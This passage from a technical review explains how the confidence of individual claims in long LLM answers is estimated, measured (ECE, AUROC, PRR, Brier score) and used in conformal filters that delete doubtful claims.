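Bouchard and colleagues also averaged the claim scores in each answer and compared the average with the share of claims that were correct. On biographies, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.73 for plain entailment and 0.57 to 0.74 for closeness. BERTScore, which measures the similarity of whole texts, had a fairly close correlation of 0.54 to 0.67, but it cannot locate errors within an answer. Semantic entropy over whole answers reached only 0.31 to 0.47. Length-normalized sequence probability had a correlation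 of 0.03 for both Gemini models but 0.47 and 0.56 for the two GPT models.

On science and geography, the best correlation for each model fell to between 0.37 and 0.62, and scores based on non-contradiction generally did best. The models were asked for "some facts" on these topics, which left them more freedom over what to include. Many samples may therefore omit a true fact, which lowers its entailment score but not its non-contradiction score.

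They set a confidence threshold on one dataset, applied it to the other and found that the F1 score of Llama's accepted claims fell by at most 0.028. The thresholds seem to transfer well largely because F1 hardly penalises a program for accepting everything. On the science and geography dataset, 73.4% of Llama's claims were correct, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.85, close to the 0.844 that the best thresholds reached.

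### What the methods cost

The table uses formulas from Bouchard and colleagues to calculate the computation needed for an answer with 25 claims, about the average in their data. "Extra generations" are further runs of a language model, including the run that extracts the claims. The last three rows follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Extra generations | Text comparisons | Access to the model |
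|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entailment, 10 samples | 11 | 250 | Text only |
| Plain entailment, 5 samples | 6 | 125 | Text only |
| Graph, 10 samples | 31 | 750 | Text only |
| One question per claim, 6 answers each | 176 | 125 | Text only |
| Stated confidence | 2 or more | None | Text only |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 1 | Several per token | Token probabilities |
| Simple probe on entities | None | None | Hidden states |

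A short answer to a question takes much less compute to generate than another biography, so counting generations overstates the compute that question-based methods need. Even so, IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the graph method. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but training it requires thousands of labelled answers. It also needs access to the model's hidden states, which many companies don't give users.

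Five samples are usually enough. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of entailment scores by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. Examining less of the text in detail also saves computation. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the entailment model's neutral probability to separate irrelevant text from uncertain text. This and other changes cut processing time by about 60% compared with dividing everything into claims.

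### Errors that every sample repeats

If all the samples give the same wrong date, 1912, plain entailment assigns the claim a confidence close to 1. Closeness is also 1, and if the model repeats the date when asked separately, semantic entropy is 0. More samples would only make the error look more certain. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next, not mistakes a model has learned from its training data.

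Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on short trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but roughly as many self-consistent ones. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two datasets:

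| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because Tan and colleagues selected errors for their lack of variation. The other rows are more informative because this selection did not guarantee that those methods would fail.

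Probes probably do better because their training labels come from outside the model. A probe can learn that certain hidden states often accompany wrong answers, even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Probes can do worse on unfamiliar questions, though. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

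The method in the last row of the table adds a probe on a second model that reads the first model's answer. This helps if the two models have learned different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But errors are not fully independent across models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit that found the same confident errors in models from different providers.

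Records of past mistakes could also help. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) trains a classifier on existing uncertainty scores and on whether the model answered similar questions correctly. If a model has often given wrong dates for prizes, the classifier can lower its confidence in another such date even when all the samples agree. The method was tested on whole answers, so using it on each claim in a biography would require a collection of labelled claims.

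### Calibrated claims and outside evidence

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combine agreement with a separate check of each claim:

confidence = α × share of samples containing the claim + (1 − α) × verifier's score

The confidence in a claim is a weighted average of the share of samples that contain it and a verifier's score for it. The weight on the share of samples is α, a number between 0 and 1 chosen using labelled examples. If one sample in five contains the claim, the verifier's score is 0.7 and α is 0.8, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. A further step can rescale these numbers to match how often claims are correct.

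The verifier can be another language model, a document retrieval system, or a web search. But the reported scores rely on the model's stated confidence or its token probabilities, so they don't measure the benefit of outside evidence.

With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the method was much better calibrated than the probability of the answer, with an ECE of 0.006, but worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.623 compared with 0.765. On TruthfulQA, where questions invite common misconceptions, its ECE for GPT-4o rose to 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to samples agreeing on falsehoods. But α was 0 in that test, so agreement had no effect on the score, and the poor calibration came from the model's stated confidence alone.

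A method that cross-examines the model with follow-up questions had a much better ECE of 0.112 for GPT-4o on the same dataset. But its ECE for Mistral-7B was 0.997, so cross-examination is not a reliable fix either. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that questions with false premises need active checking, through cross-examination or retrieval.

A reliable source that dates the prize to 1911 counts against the 1912 claim, however many samples repeat it. Looking up every claim takes a lot of work, but checking only the low-confidence claims would miss errors that the model repeats every time, because those errors get high confidence. Some checks should therefore go to high-confidence claims, especially where a mistake would do the most harm.

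## Measuring how good the confidence estimates are

Suppose a method gives a confidence to every claim in two biographies, each with ten claims. In biography A, nine claims are right, and the method gives each of the ten a confidence of 0.9. In biography B, one claim is right, and the method gives each of the ten a confidence of 0.1.

These confidences have a perfect ECE of 0, because 90% of the claims at 0.9 are right and 10% of the claims at 0.1 are right. Their AUROC over all twenty claims is 0.90, while the best that Bouchard and colleagues measured was 0.80. But every claim in answer A has the same confidence, so a reader may have to check all ten to find the wrong one.

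### Comparing claims across answers and within them

AUROC compares pairs of claims, one right and one wrong. For a right claim i and a wrong claim j, let s(i, j) be 1 if i has the higher confidence, ½ if they tie and 0 if j has the higher confidence. Then

pooled AUROC = sum of s(i, j) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

within-answer AUROC = sum of s(i, j) over pairs from the same answer ÷ number of such pairs

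The example has ten right claims and ten wrong ones, which make a hundred pairs:

| Right claim from | Wrong claim from | Pairs | s(i, j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 81 | 1 |
| A | A | 9 | ½ |
| B | B | 9 | ½ |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90. Only 18 pairs come from the same answer, and all of them are ties, so the within-answer AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

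Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) call these two measures macro-AUROC and micro-AUROC in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. They take the names from *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which scores the separate ideas in an answer. The names are easy to misread because elsewhere in machine learning a macro-average usually gives every group equal weight and a micro-average pools everything.

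In a large test, hardly any pairs of claims come from the same answer. With 500 biographies of similar length and accuracy, about one pair in 500 does. Pooled AUROC therefore mostly compares claims about different people, and a method can score well by assigning lower confidence to claims about people the model knows little about.

This effect can be large. Suppose half of the claims are about well-known people and half are about obscure ones, and that 80% of the first group and 16% of the second are right, as in ChatGPT's FActScore biographies. If every claim about a well-known person gets a confidence of 0.80 and every claim about an obscure person gets 0.16, the pooled AUROC is 0.82, about as high as the best claim-level methods achieve. Yet these confidences can't distinguish between any two claims about the same person. A pooled AUROC of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a method can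 find the errors in a biography. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) computes its scores over several datasets joined together, so a method could also score higher by recognising which dataset is hardest.

Within-answer AUROC leaves out answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, because they contain no pairs of right and wrong claims, and it leaves out more answers as models improve. The formula above also gives long, mixed answers most of the weight. An answer with twenty right and twenty wrong claims has 400 pairs, while answer A has nine. Computing an AUROC for each answer and averaging the results avoids this, but the AUROC for an answer with one wrong claim depends entirely on where that claim ranks.

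### Matching the metric to the decision

An editor who will print any claim with less than a 5% chance of being wrong needs calibrated confidence estimates, but a good ranking is enough for choosing which three claims to check.

| Decision | Metric | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Is this claim safe enough to use? | ECE | 0 |
| Which claims in a large collection should someone check first? | Pooled AUROC | 0.90 |
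| Which claims in this answer should someone check first? | Within-answer AUROC | 0.50 |
| How many of the least certain claims should a program drop? | Rejection curve or PRR | 0.80 |

Liang and colleagues found that 81 of the 146 papers that test correctness report only ranking metrics, so those papers don't show whether a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

A rejection curve shows the accuracy of the remaining claims as a program drops claims in order from lowest confidence to highest. In the example, accuracy starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 once all of B's claims are gone. After that it stays at 0.9 on average, because A's claims all have the same confidence. With the ideal order, accuracy would reach 1 after the same number of claims had been dropped.

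The areas under the actual, ideal and random curves are 0.777, 0.847 and 0.500, so the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is (0.777 − 0.500) ÷ (0.847 − 0.500) = 0.80. Like pooled AUROC, PRR doesn't show what happens within each answer. Here, the program has rejected B's one right claim and kept A's wrong one.

*Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses the plain area under the curve to test how well uncertainty indicates when a model should abstain. This area also depends on how accurate the model is. If 90% of the claims are right, dropping them in random order gives an area of about 0.9. PRR corrects for this by subtracting the area under the random-order curve.

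PRR adds little to AUROC when claims are simply right or wrong, and Amit and colleagues found the two almost perfectly correlated. PRR is more useful for outputs graded on a scale, such as translations. If a program can drop only 5% of its claims, the curve at 5% is a better guide than PRR, which also averages over cut-offs that would delete nearly everything.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

A method can give everything a confidence equal to the average accuracy. This trick is harder to spot in long answers because the method can use a different constant for each answer, as in A and B, which makes the numbers look informative.

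Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose every claim has a confidence of 0.8, but 95% of the claims about well-known people are right and only 65% of the claims about obscure people are. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of claim, the ECE is 0, even though 0.8 is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Calculating ECE separately for each group would reveal the problem.

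The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For example, 100 claims might have a confidence of 0.62, with 80 of them right, and another 100 a confidence of 0.78, with 60 of them right. With bins 0.1 wide, each group has its own bin and a gap of 0.18, so the ECE is 0.18. With bins 0.2 wide, both groups fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0.

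Narrower bins can make the measurement worse, because they contain fewer claims. If a bin holds five independent claims, each with confidence 0.8 and an 80% chance of being correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy will average about 0.13 by chance. With 500 such claims, it will average about 0.01.

Reducing ECE can make a score less useful. One way to recalibrate is to replace every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy. This method gave the lowest ECE of those that Amit and colleagues compared, but it made the ranking worse, probably because all the claims in a bin end up tied.

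### What proper scoring rules add

A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on the confidence and on whether the claim was right. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other confidence does worse. Consider a claim with a 70% chance of being right:

| Penalty | Expected penalty at 0.7 | Expected penalty at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference from the outcome | 0.42 | 0.30 |
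| Squared difference (Brier score) | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The absolute difference rewards overconfidence, so it is not proper. The Brier score is strictly proper. For a claim with a probability p of being right and a confidence c,

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues use these terms to derive a minimum penalty for models that state only a few high values. If a model never goes below 0.9, a claim with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of at least 0.21 + 0.36 = 0.57. Always stating 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.25.

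Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalises giving every claim the same confidence, but what counts as a good score depends on how many claims are right. If half are right, 0.09 is a good score, because a constant confidence of 0.5 would get 0.25. If 90% are right, 0.09 is no better than the score from a constant confidence of 0.9.

The Brier score for A and B is 0.09, which looks good because half of the twenty claims are right. To test whether a method's confidence estimates carry information about individual claims, we can compare the method with a baseline that gives every claim the true share of right claims in its answer. That baseline also scores 0.09 here. No method that gives all the claims in an answer the same confidence can beat this baseline, so a lower score is good evidence that the method distinguishes between claims in the same answer.

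### Calibration of claims and of whole answers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, applied these metrics to individual claims, an approach they call atomic calibration. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models described 500 people, answered 1,140 LongFact questions and wrote about 7,917 subjects from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google Search.

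The best basic method for biographies scored each claim by the share of 20 further samples that supported it. Depending on the model, it had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84. The study treats every claim as a separate data point, so some of that AUROC may come from differences between the people the biographies describe.

On LongFact, the metrics disagreed about which method was best. These are the results for Qwen2-7B:

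| Confidence in each claim | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.626 |
| Share of samples that support it | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.819 |

Anyone who looked only at ECE would choose the rating, even though it is much worse at separating right claims from wrong ones. The difference in ECE is also small compared with the possible errors in the labels. Zhang, Yang and colleagues checked 30 samples by hand and found an error rate of 6.4%, including mistakes in splitting the text.

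Combining the two methods can help. For Llama3-8B's biographies, a weighted average that also accounted for how much the two scores disagreed had an ECE of 0.041, compared with 0.100 for sample agreement alone. AUROC rose only from 0.831 to 0.852.

They also measured the calibration of whole answers by comparing the average confidence of the claims with the share that were right. Here are three results for biographies:

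| Model and method | ECE for claims | ECE for whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, share of supporting samples | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Mistral-7B, P(True) with the topic shown | 0.248 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2-7B, own rating | 0.415 | 0.407 |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that models that appear well calibrated on whole answers do poorly on individual claims. The practical warning is sound, but the difference is partly arithmetic, because errors cancel when claims are averaged. Suppose every answer has five claims at 0.9, of which three are right, and five at 0.5, of which four are right. The average confidence and the share of right claims are both 0.7, so the whole-answer ECE is 0. The claim ECE is 0.3, and the within-answer AUROC is 0.38, worse than guessing. When all answers have the same number of claims, averaging never raises the Brier score, so we learn little about the model from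 a lower score on whole answers.

ECE can also disagree in the other direction. Take these two answers:

| | Claims at 0.9 | Claims at 0.5 | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 7 of 8 right | 0 of 2 right | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Another answer | 2 of 2 right | 5 of 8 right | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Nine of the ten claims given 0.9 confidence are right, and five of the ten given 0.5 are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) for claims is 0. The ECE for whole answers is 0.12. Good calibration on claims therefore does not guarantee good calibration on whole answers, and a study should report calibration at the level where people will use the confidence estimates.

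In the study, refusing the least certain 10% of Mistral-7B's biographies reportedly raised its factuality score from 0.403 to 0.465. If the score is a plain average over biographies, it could not exceed 0.403 ÷ 0.9 = 0.448, even if the refused biographies contained no correct facts. Either the biographies were not weighted equally or the figures contain a mistake.

### When correctness is a matter of degree

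Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that "70% confident" is ambiguous for a long answer. It could mean a 70% chance that the answer is entirely right, or certainty that it is 70% right. They replace the single number with a probability for each possible grade:

1. Grade each answer on a scale such as 0 to 5, and rescale the grades to run from 0 to 1.
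2. Estimate the model's probability for each grade. The model can grade its own answer several times, or a program can compare the answer with other samples and treat the similarities as grades.
3. Calculate a separate ECE for each grade.
4. Average these, weighting each grade by how often it occurs. The result is called ECE-M.

An answer with an even chance of being perfect or worthless then looks different from one that is certainly half right, whereas a single expected grade would be 0.5 for both.

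Huang and colleagues tested five models on three question-answering datasets and one set of news summaries. GPT-4 graded three of the four datasets. They also measured the correlation between expected and actual grades, and a selective F1 score for how well confidence picks out answers above a chosen grade. These are averages over the five models on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers:

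| Method | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other samples | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.616 |
| Repeated self-grading | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.585 |
| Sequence probability | 0.282 | 0.007 | 0 |

Sequence probability is useless here because it puts almost everything on the lowest grade, yet its ECE-M is slightly better than self-grading's. Selective F1 has a different bias, since it favours models that write more good answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest selective F1 on all four datasets, although its ECE-M and correlation on ASQA were the worst of the five models.

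ECE-M also doesn't account for how far apart the grades are. If the true grade of every answer is 0.8, a model that always predicts 0.6 gets the same ECE-M as one that always predicts 0. The continuous ranked probability score, which Liang and colleagues list for graded outcomes, does account for this distance. When a prediction puts all its probability on one grade, the penalty is the distance from the true grade, so it would be 0.2 for predicting 0.6 and 0.8 for predicting 0.

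### Why error bars must count answers

Errors cluster within answers, so a thousand claims from a hundred answers are weaker evidence than a thousand independent claims. Amit and colleagues found that once about 15% of the earlier parts of an answer were wrong, the next part was right only about half the time.

Suppose 80% of the thousand claims are right. If the claims were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. If all the claims in each answer were right or wrong together, there would effectively be only a hundred observations, and the margin would be about 8 points. For real answers, the margin falls somewhere in between.

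Resampling whole answers takes care of this without having to estimate how strongly the claims are related:

1. Draw 100 answers at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and keep all the claims in each.
2. Recalculate the metric.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

One way to compare two methods is to apply both to the same resampled answers and compute the difference between their scores each time. Hard answers tend to lower both scores, so the difference usually varies less than either score. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses this approach to test whether uncertainty methods beat answer length. It had no record of which prompts came from the same source document, so its intervals don't account for that dependence and may be too narrow. Where such records exist, the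 resampling should draw all prompts from a document together. It should also keep together multiple biographies that a model writes of the same person.

### What the answer leaves out

All the claim-level metrics described so far score only claims that the model has written. If a biography of Marie Curie never mentions her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, there is no confidence estimate to compare with a verdict. A biography that says only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", with a confidence of 1, has a perfect ECE and Brier score, but its recall is 0.05 if that is one of 20 facts the reader wants.

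Refusals nearly disappear from pooled results for the same reason, since they contribute few claims or none. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that about 6% of Mistral-8x7B's answers had fewer than ten claims, and most of those were refusals.

This can also distort comparisons between models. A model that writes only about famous events may be better calibrated than one that includes obscure details, because its claims are easier to get right. Comparisons of confidence methods should use the same answers, and comparisons of models should report how much each model covered.

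Measuring omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. Amit and colleagues have one because their tasks have a single correct output. Precision and recall were so closely correlated on those tasks (0.98) that they report only precision, but the correlation may not hold for biographies, where a model can write less. Huang and colleagues count omissions in QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists. Their grade combines precision with recall, and an answer needs only five correct items for full recall. A model's confidence in that grade therefore covers missing items as well as wrong ones.

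One option for open-ended answers is to give a separate confidence estimate for completeness. Someone can check whether a biography of Curie mentions both of her Nobel Prizes, even if it mentions neither. Deciding which omissions matter is difficult, because no biography includes everything.

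## Moving from the parts to the whole answer

Suppose a biography has twenty claims and a well-calibrated method gives each one a confidence of 0.95. The expected share of correct claims is 0.95, but the chance that the whole biography is correct could be 0.36, 0.95 or even 0. It depends on how the errors are related, which can't be worked out from the twenty confidences alone.

### What a reader may want to know

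An editor who wants to know how much correction a text needs should look at the expected share of correct claims. This is the mean of the confidences assigned to the claims, regardless of how the errors are related.

The mean is reliable only if the confidences are calibrated for the kind of answer being scored. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, recalibrated the confidences of claims in biographies written by Llama 2 7B. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was then about 0.015 over all claims, but about 0.24 for the worst group, which was people from Europe or the Middle East with little information in the public database Wikidata.

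Someone who plans to publish a text without checking it needs to know the chance that every claim is correct. If errors are independent, this is the product of the claims' confidences. For 20 claims with a confidence of 0.95 each, it is 0.36. The product also magnifies small calibration errors. If the confidence should have been 0.97 for each claim, the mean confidence is off by only 0.02, but the chance of an error-free text is 0.54 instead of 0.36.

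For medical advice, the chance of a serious error may matter most. Suppose each of the twenty claims has a 0.05 chance of being wrong, and three of them are about the dose of a drug. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. Otherwise, it lies between 0.05, the risk for a single claim, and 0.15, the sum of the three risks. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but the same reasoning gives a range from 0.05 to 1 for an error anywhere in the twenty claims.

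If some errors are worse than others, we can multiply each claim's chance of being wrong by the harm that error would do, then add up the results. This gives the expected harm and, like the mean, doesn't require the errors to be independent. Someone still has to decide how harmful each error would be.

### When errors come together

In each row of this table, a claim picked at random has a 95% chance of being correct:

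| How errors occur in answers with 20 claims | Expected share correct | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has exactly one error | 0.95 | 0 |
| Errors are independent | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Claims are 99% accurate on half of the topics and 91% accurate on the other half | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 90% of answers are entirely correct, and half of the claims in the rest are wrong at random | 0.95 | 0.90 |
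| 95% of answers are entirely correct and 5% are entirely wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the rows below the second, the errors are positively dependent, so one error makes others in the same answer more likely. This raises the chance of a perfect answer because the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. That chance can't exceed the lowest confidence of any claim, which is 0.95 here.

Better confidences can remove some of the dependence. In the third row, a method that distinguished easy topics from hard ones would give each claim a confidence of 0.99 on an easy topic and 0.91 on a hard one. Multiplying the confidences within each answer would then correctly give 0.82 for an easy topic and 0.15 for a hard one, which average 0.48.

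The parts of an answer also depend on each other because of how the answer is written. Amit and colleagues found that errors tend to follow errors. Multiplying the parts' probabilities of being correct will then usually give too low a probability for the whole answer, but we can't tell how much too low without labelled answers.

### Removing weak claims

A program can also change the answer instead of only scoring it. It deletes the claims with low confidence and has a language model write a new answer from the rest. Here is the ten-claim Curie biography with invented confidences and a cut-off of 0.72:

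| Claim | Verdict | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, birth year, polonium, radium, physics prize, year of death | All true | 0.85 to 0.98 | Kept |
| Married Pierre Curie in 1895 | True | 0.70 | Deleted |
| Died in Paris | False | 0.55 | Deleted |
| Studied at the Sorbonne | True | 0.50 | Deleted |
| Won the chemistry prize in 1912 | False | 0.21 | Deleted |

The share of correct claims rises from 80% to 100%, but the biography loses two of its eight true claims.

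The filter can also start from several answers. For each of 180 people, *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* collected claims from five sampled biographies, dropped the claims with low closeness, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo combine the rest. When the filtered biographies had as many claims as the model's ordinary answers, they were up to 18% more accurate.

Using closeness improved accuracy by 2% to 4% over the best competing method, and it kept 70% more true claims at 95% precision. Drawing on several samples helped when the answer needed many claims, but filtering one answer reached a higher peak accuracy.

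An empty answer gets a perfect factuality score in these tests, so the researchers also counted the claims that remained. A cut-off can make the text as accurate as required by removing enough of it.

### Setting the cut-off with labelled answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut-off so that a target share of filtered answers, such as 90%, contain no false claims. Their approach is a conformal method, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate on similar new cases. For n labelled answers and a target error rate α, it works like this:

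1. Collect n answers to the kind of request the system will receive. Split them into claims, give each claim a confidence, and label it true or false.
2. Give each answer a score equal to the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or 0 if it has no false claims. Deleting every claim at or below this score would remove all the errors.
3. Calculate (n + 1) × (1 − α) and round up to a whole number k. The threshold is the kth smallest score.
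4. In a new answer, delete every claim with a confidence at or below the threshold, and merge the remaining claims into a text.

The Curie biography has a score of 0.55, the confidence of the false claim that she died in Paris. Suppose it is one of 99 labelled biographies and the target error rate is 10%. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the program deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.72 or less from a new biography.

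This works because the new biography's score, though still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, as long as the new request comes from the same source as the others. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, and the filter removes every false claim.

If no scores are tied, the probability that the filtered answer contains no false claims is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1), where α is the target error rate and n is the number of labelled answers. With 99 labelled answers, the strictest usable target is a 1% error rate, and the threshold is then the largest of the 99 scores. A lower target would require deleting every claim.

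The method doesn't assume that the confidences are calibrated or that errors are independent. It gives each labelled answer one score, which already reflects any tendency for errors to occur together. The guarantee would hold even with random confidences, but the filter would then have to delete nearly everything.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. They scored confidence in each claim by counting the times it appeared in five further samples, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

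Only about 25% of the original biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and removed about half of the claims. About 75% of the answers to questions people had typed into Google were correct before filtering, as were about 75% of the answers to competition mathematics problems. Filtering raised both figures by about 15 percentage points, and removed about a quarter of the claims from the Google answers and a tenth from the mathematics answers.

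Filtered answers can be rather bare. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name. Filtering left only the blues guitarist, with his years of birth and death.

### What the guarantee means

Suppose someone repeatedly collects 99 labelled answers, sets the threshold, and filters one new answer from the same source. On average, at least 90% of those filtered answers will contain no claim that the labellers would call false. This is a useful promise, but it is easy to read too much into it:

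- The rate can differ between kinds of request. If half of the requests are about well-known people and half are about obscure ones, 98% of the first group's answers and 82% of the second group's could be free of errors.
- One particular set of 99 answers may give a threshold that is too low or too high. If the scores have no ties, the long-run success rate varies between such sets with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Mohri and Hashimoto measured about 0.09 when they set the threshold on half of their 50 answers and tested it on the other half. Part of that variation comes from having so few test answers.
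- Omissions don't count as errors, so even an empty answer is a success. If 30 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 contain a false claim, the overall success rate is 90%, but 14% of the answers with any content contain an error.
- The merging step must not add or change any claims. A language model that writes the final text could introduce an error after the filter has finished.

Some users will accept a few errors in return for more text. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version of their method that guarantees a minimum share of correct claims, such as 70%, in a chosen proportion of answers. They found that it kept few additional claims.

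### Adapting to the request

Liu and Wu tested the guarantee on biographies of 8,541 people written by two 7-billion-parameter models. They sorted the people into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as sex, nationality and how much information Wikidata has about them. The ordinary method met its targets overall, but in some settings the success rate within groups missed them by as much as 0.1 on average.

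One repair starts with a single threshold and finds the group with the largest error, accounting for group size. It resets the threshold for that group, then repeats the process with the next group. Another repair predicts the threshold using a regression that includes group membership.

For Mistral 7B's biographies of people with little information in Wikidata, adding the groups to the regression reduced the error at a 90% target from 0.066 to 0.012. But in the five groups where it did worst, the average error rose from 0.020 to 0.030.

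In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) also vary the threshold with features of the request, so that the guarantee holds within groups chosen in advance. On biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, their filter kept more claims about people with popular Wikipedia pages and fewer about obscure people. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the available confidence scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of no false claims.

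They also wanted the filter to delete fewer claims, so on medical questions they trained a weighted combination of four confidence scores to keep as many as possible. At a fixed 90% target, the filter kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% when it used only agreement between samples.

They also tried relaxing the target for each question. The program chooses a target predicted to keep at least 70% of the claims, then reports that target with the answer. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were free of errors. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it.

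An answer with a stated 63% chance of having no errors is more informative than no answer, but that figure means that more than a third of such answers contain an error. The correctness labels are also a weak standard for medicine, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and a language model had written many of the references.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) avoids choosing groups by predicting a threshold from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. It then corrects the predictions using a separate set of labelled answers.

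### When one step relies on another

A filter can usually delete one fact from a biography without affecting the others, but later steps in a proof may depend on the one it deletes. In a proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the filter deletes the equation, a reader can't see why p² is even.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, had GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps rely on which. When their filter deletes a step, it also deletes every step that relies on it. They set the threshold using whole sets of steps, so the guarantee is that every remaining step is correct and has the support it needs. On competition mathematics problems, the filter met this standard for 90% of solutions while keeping close to 80% of the steps.

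The filtered solutions were also a better starting point for another attempt. When GPT filled in the gaps in solutions filtered with a 5% error target, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. When the filter ignored the links between steps, the error rate fell only to 26%.

This approach did not work for biographies. Facts about a person have no inherent logical order, so GPT-4o's graphs of them were nonsensical and sometimes circular. The graphs also represent logical support, which is different from correlation between errors. For example, Curie's birthplace doesn't follow from her place of death, but a model that confuses her with someone else may get both wrong.

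Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that hand-designed scores can still remove up to 60% of true claims when the target is above 90%. They train a score that combines up to 30 features of a step, including its position in the graph and how often it appears in other samples. During training, they replace the filter's keep-or-delete decisions with smooth approximations, so small changes to the weights have measurable effects. They then use the trained score in the original filter, which preserves the guarantee.

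The extra features can help retain correct steps that a model rarely produces. GPT-5-mini solved one problem in twelve correct steps using Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. Because the model rarely used that approach in other samples, the score based on agreement kept none of the steps, while the trained score kept nine.

The largest reported gain is less impressive in absolute terms. At a 97% target, the trained score kept 141% more claims, but this was an increase from 0.73 to 1.76 claims per solution, out of an average of 7.3. The success rate was also slightly below the target. At 98% and 99%, the filter deleted every claim, because the dataset of 202 problems was too small to set such strict thresholds reliably.

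### Empty answers and changing requests

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, argue that the usual success rate doesn't show how little text can remain. They tested models that were given a reference text with each question. Besides the success rate, they measured how many answers had any claims left, how many of those were free of errors, and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. At strict targets, many answers were empty or had too little text to be useful, even though the model had received the information it needed.

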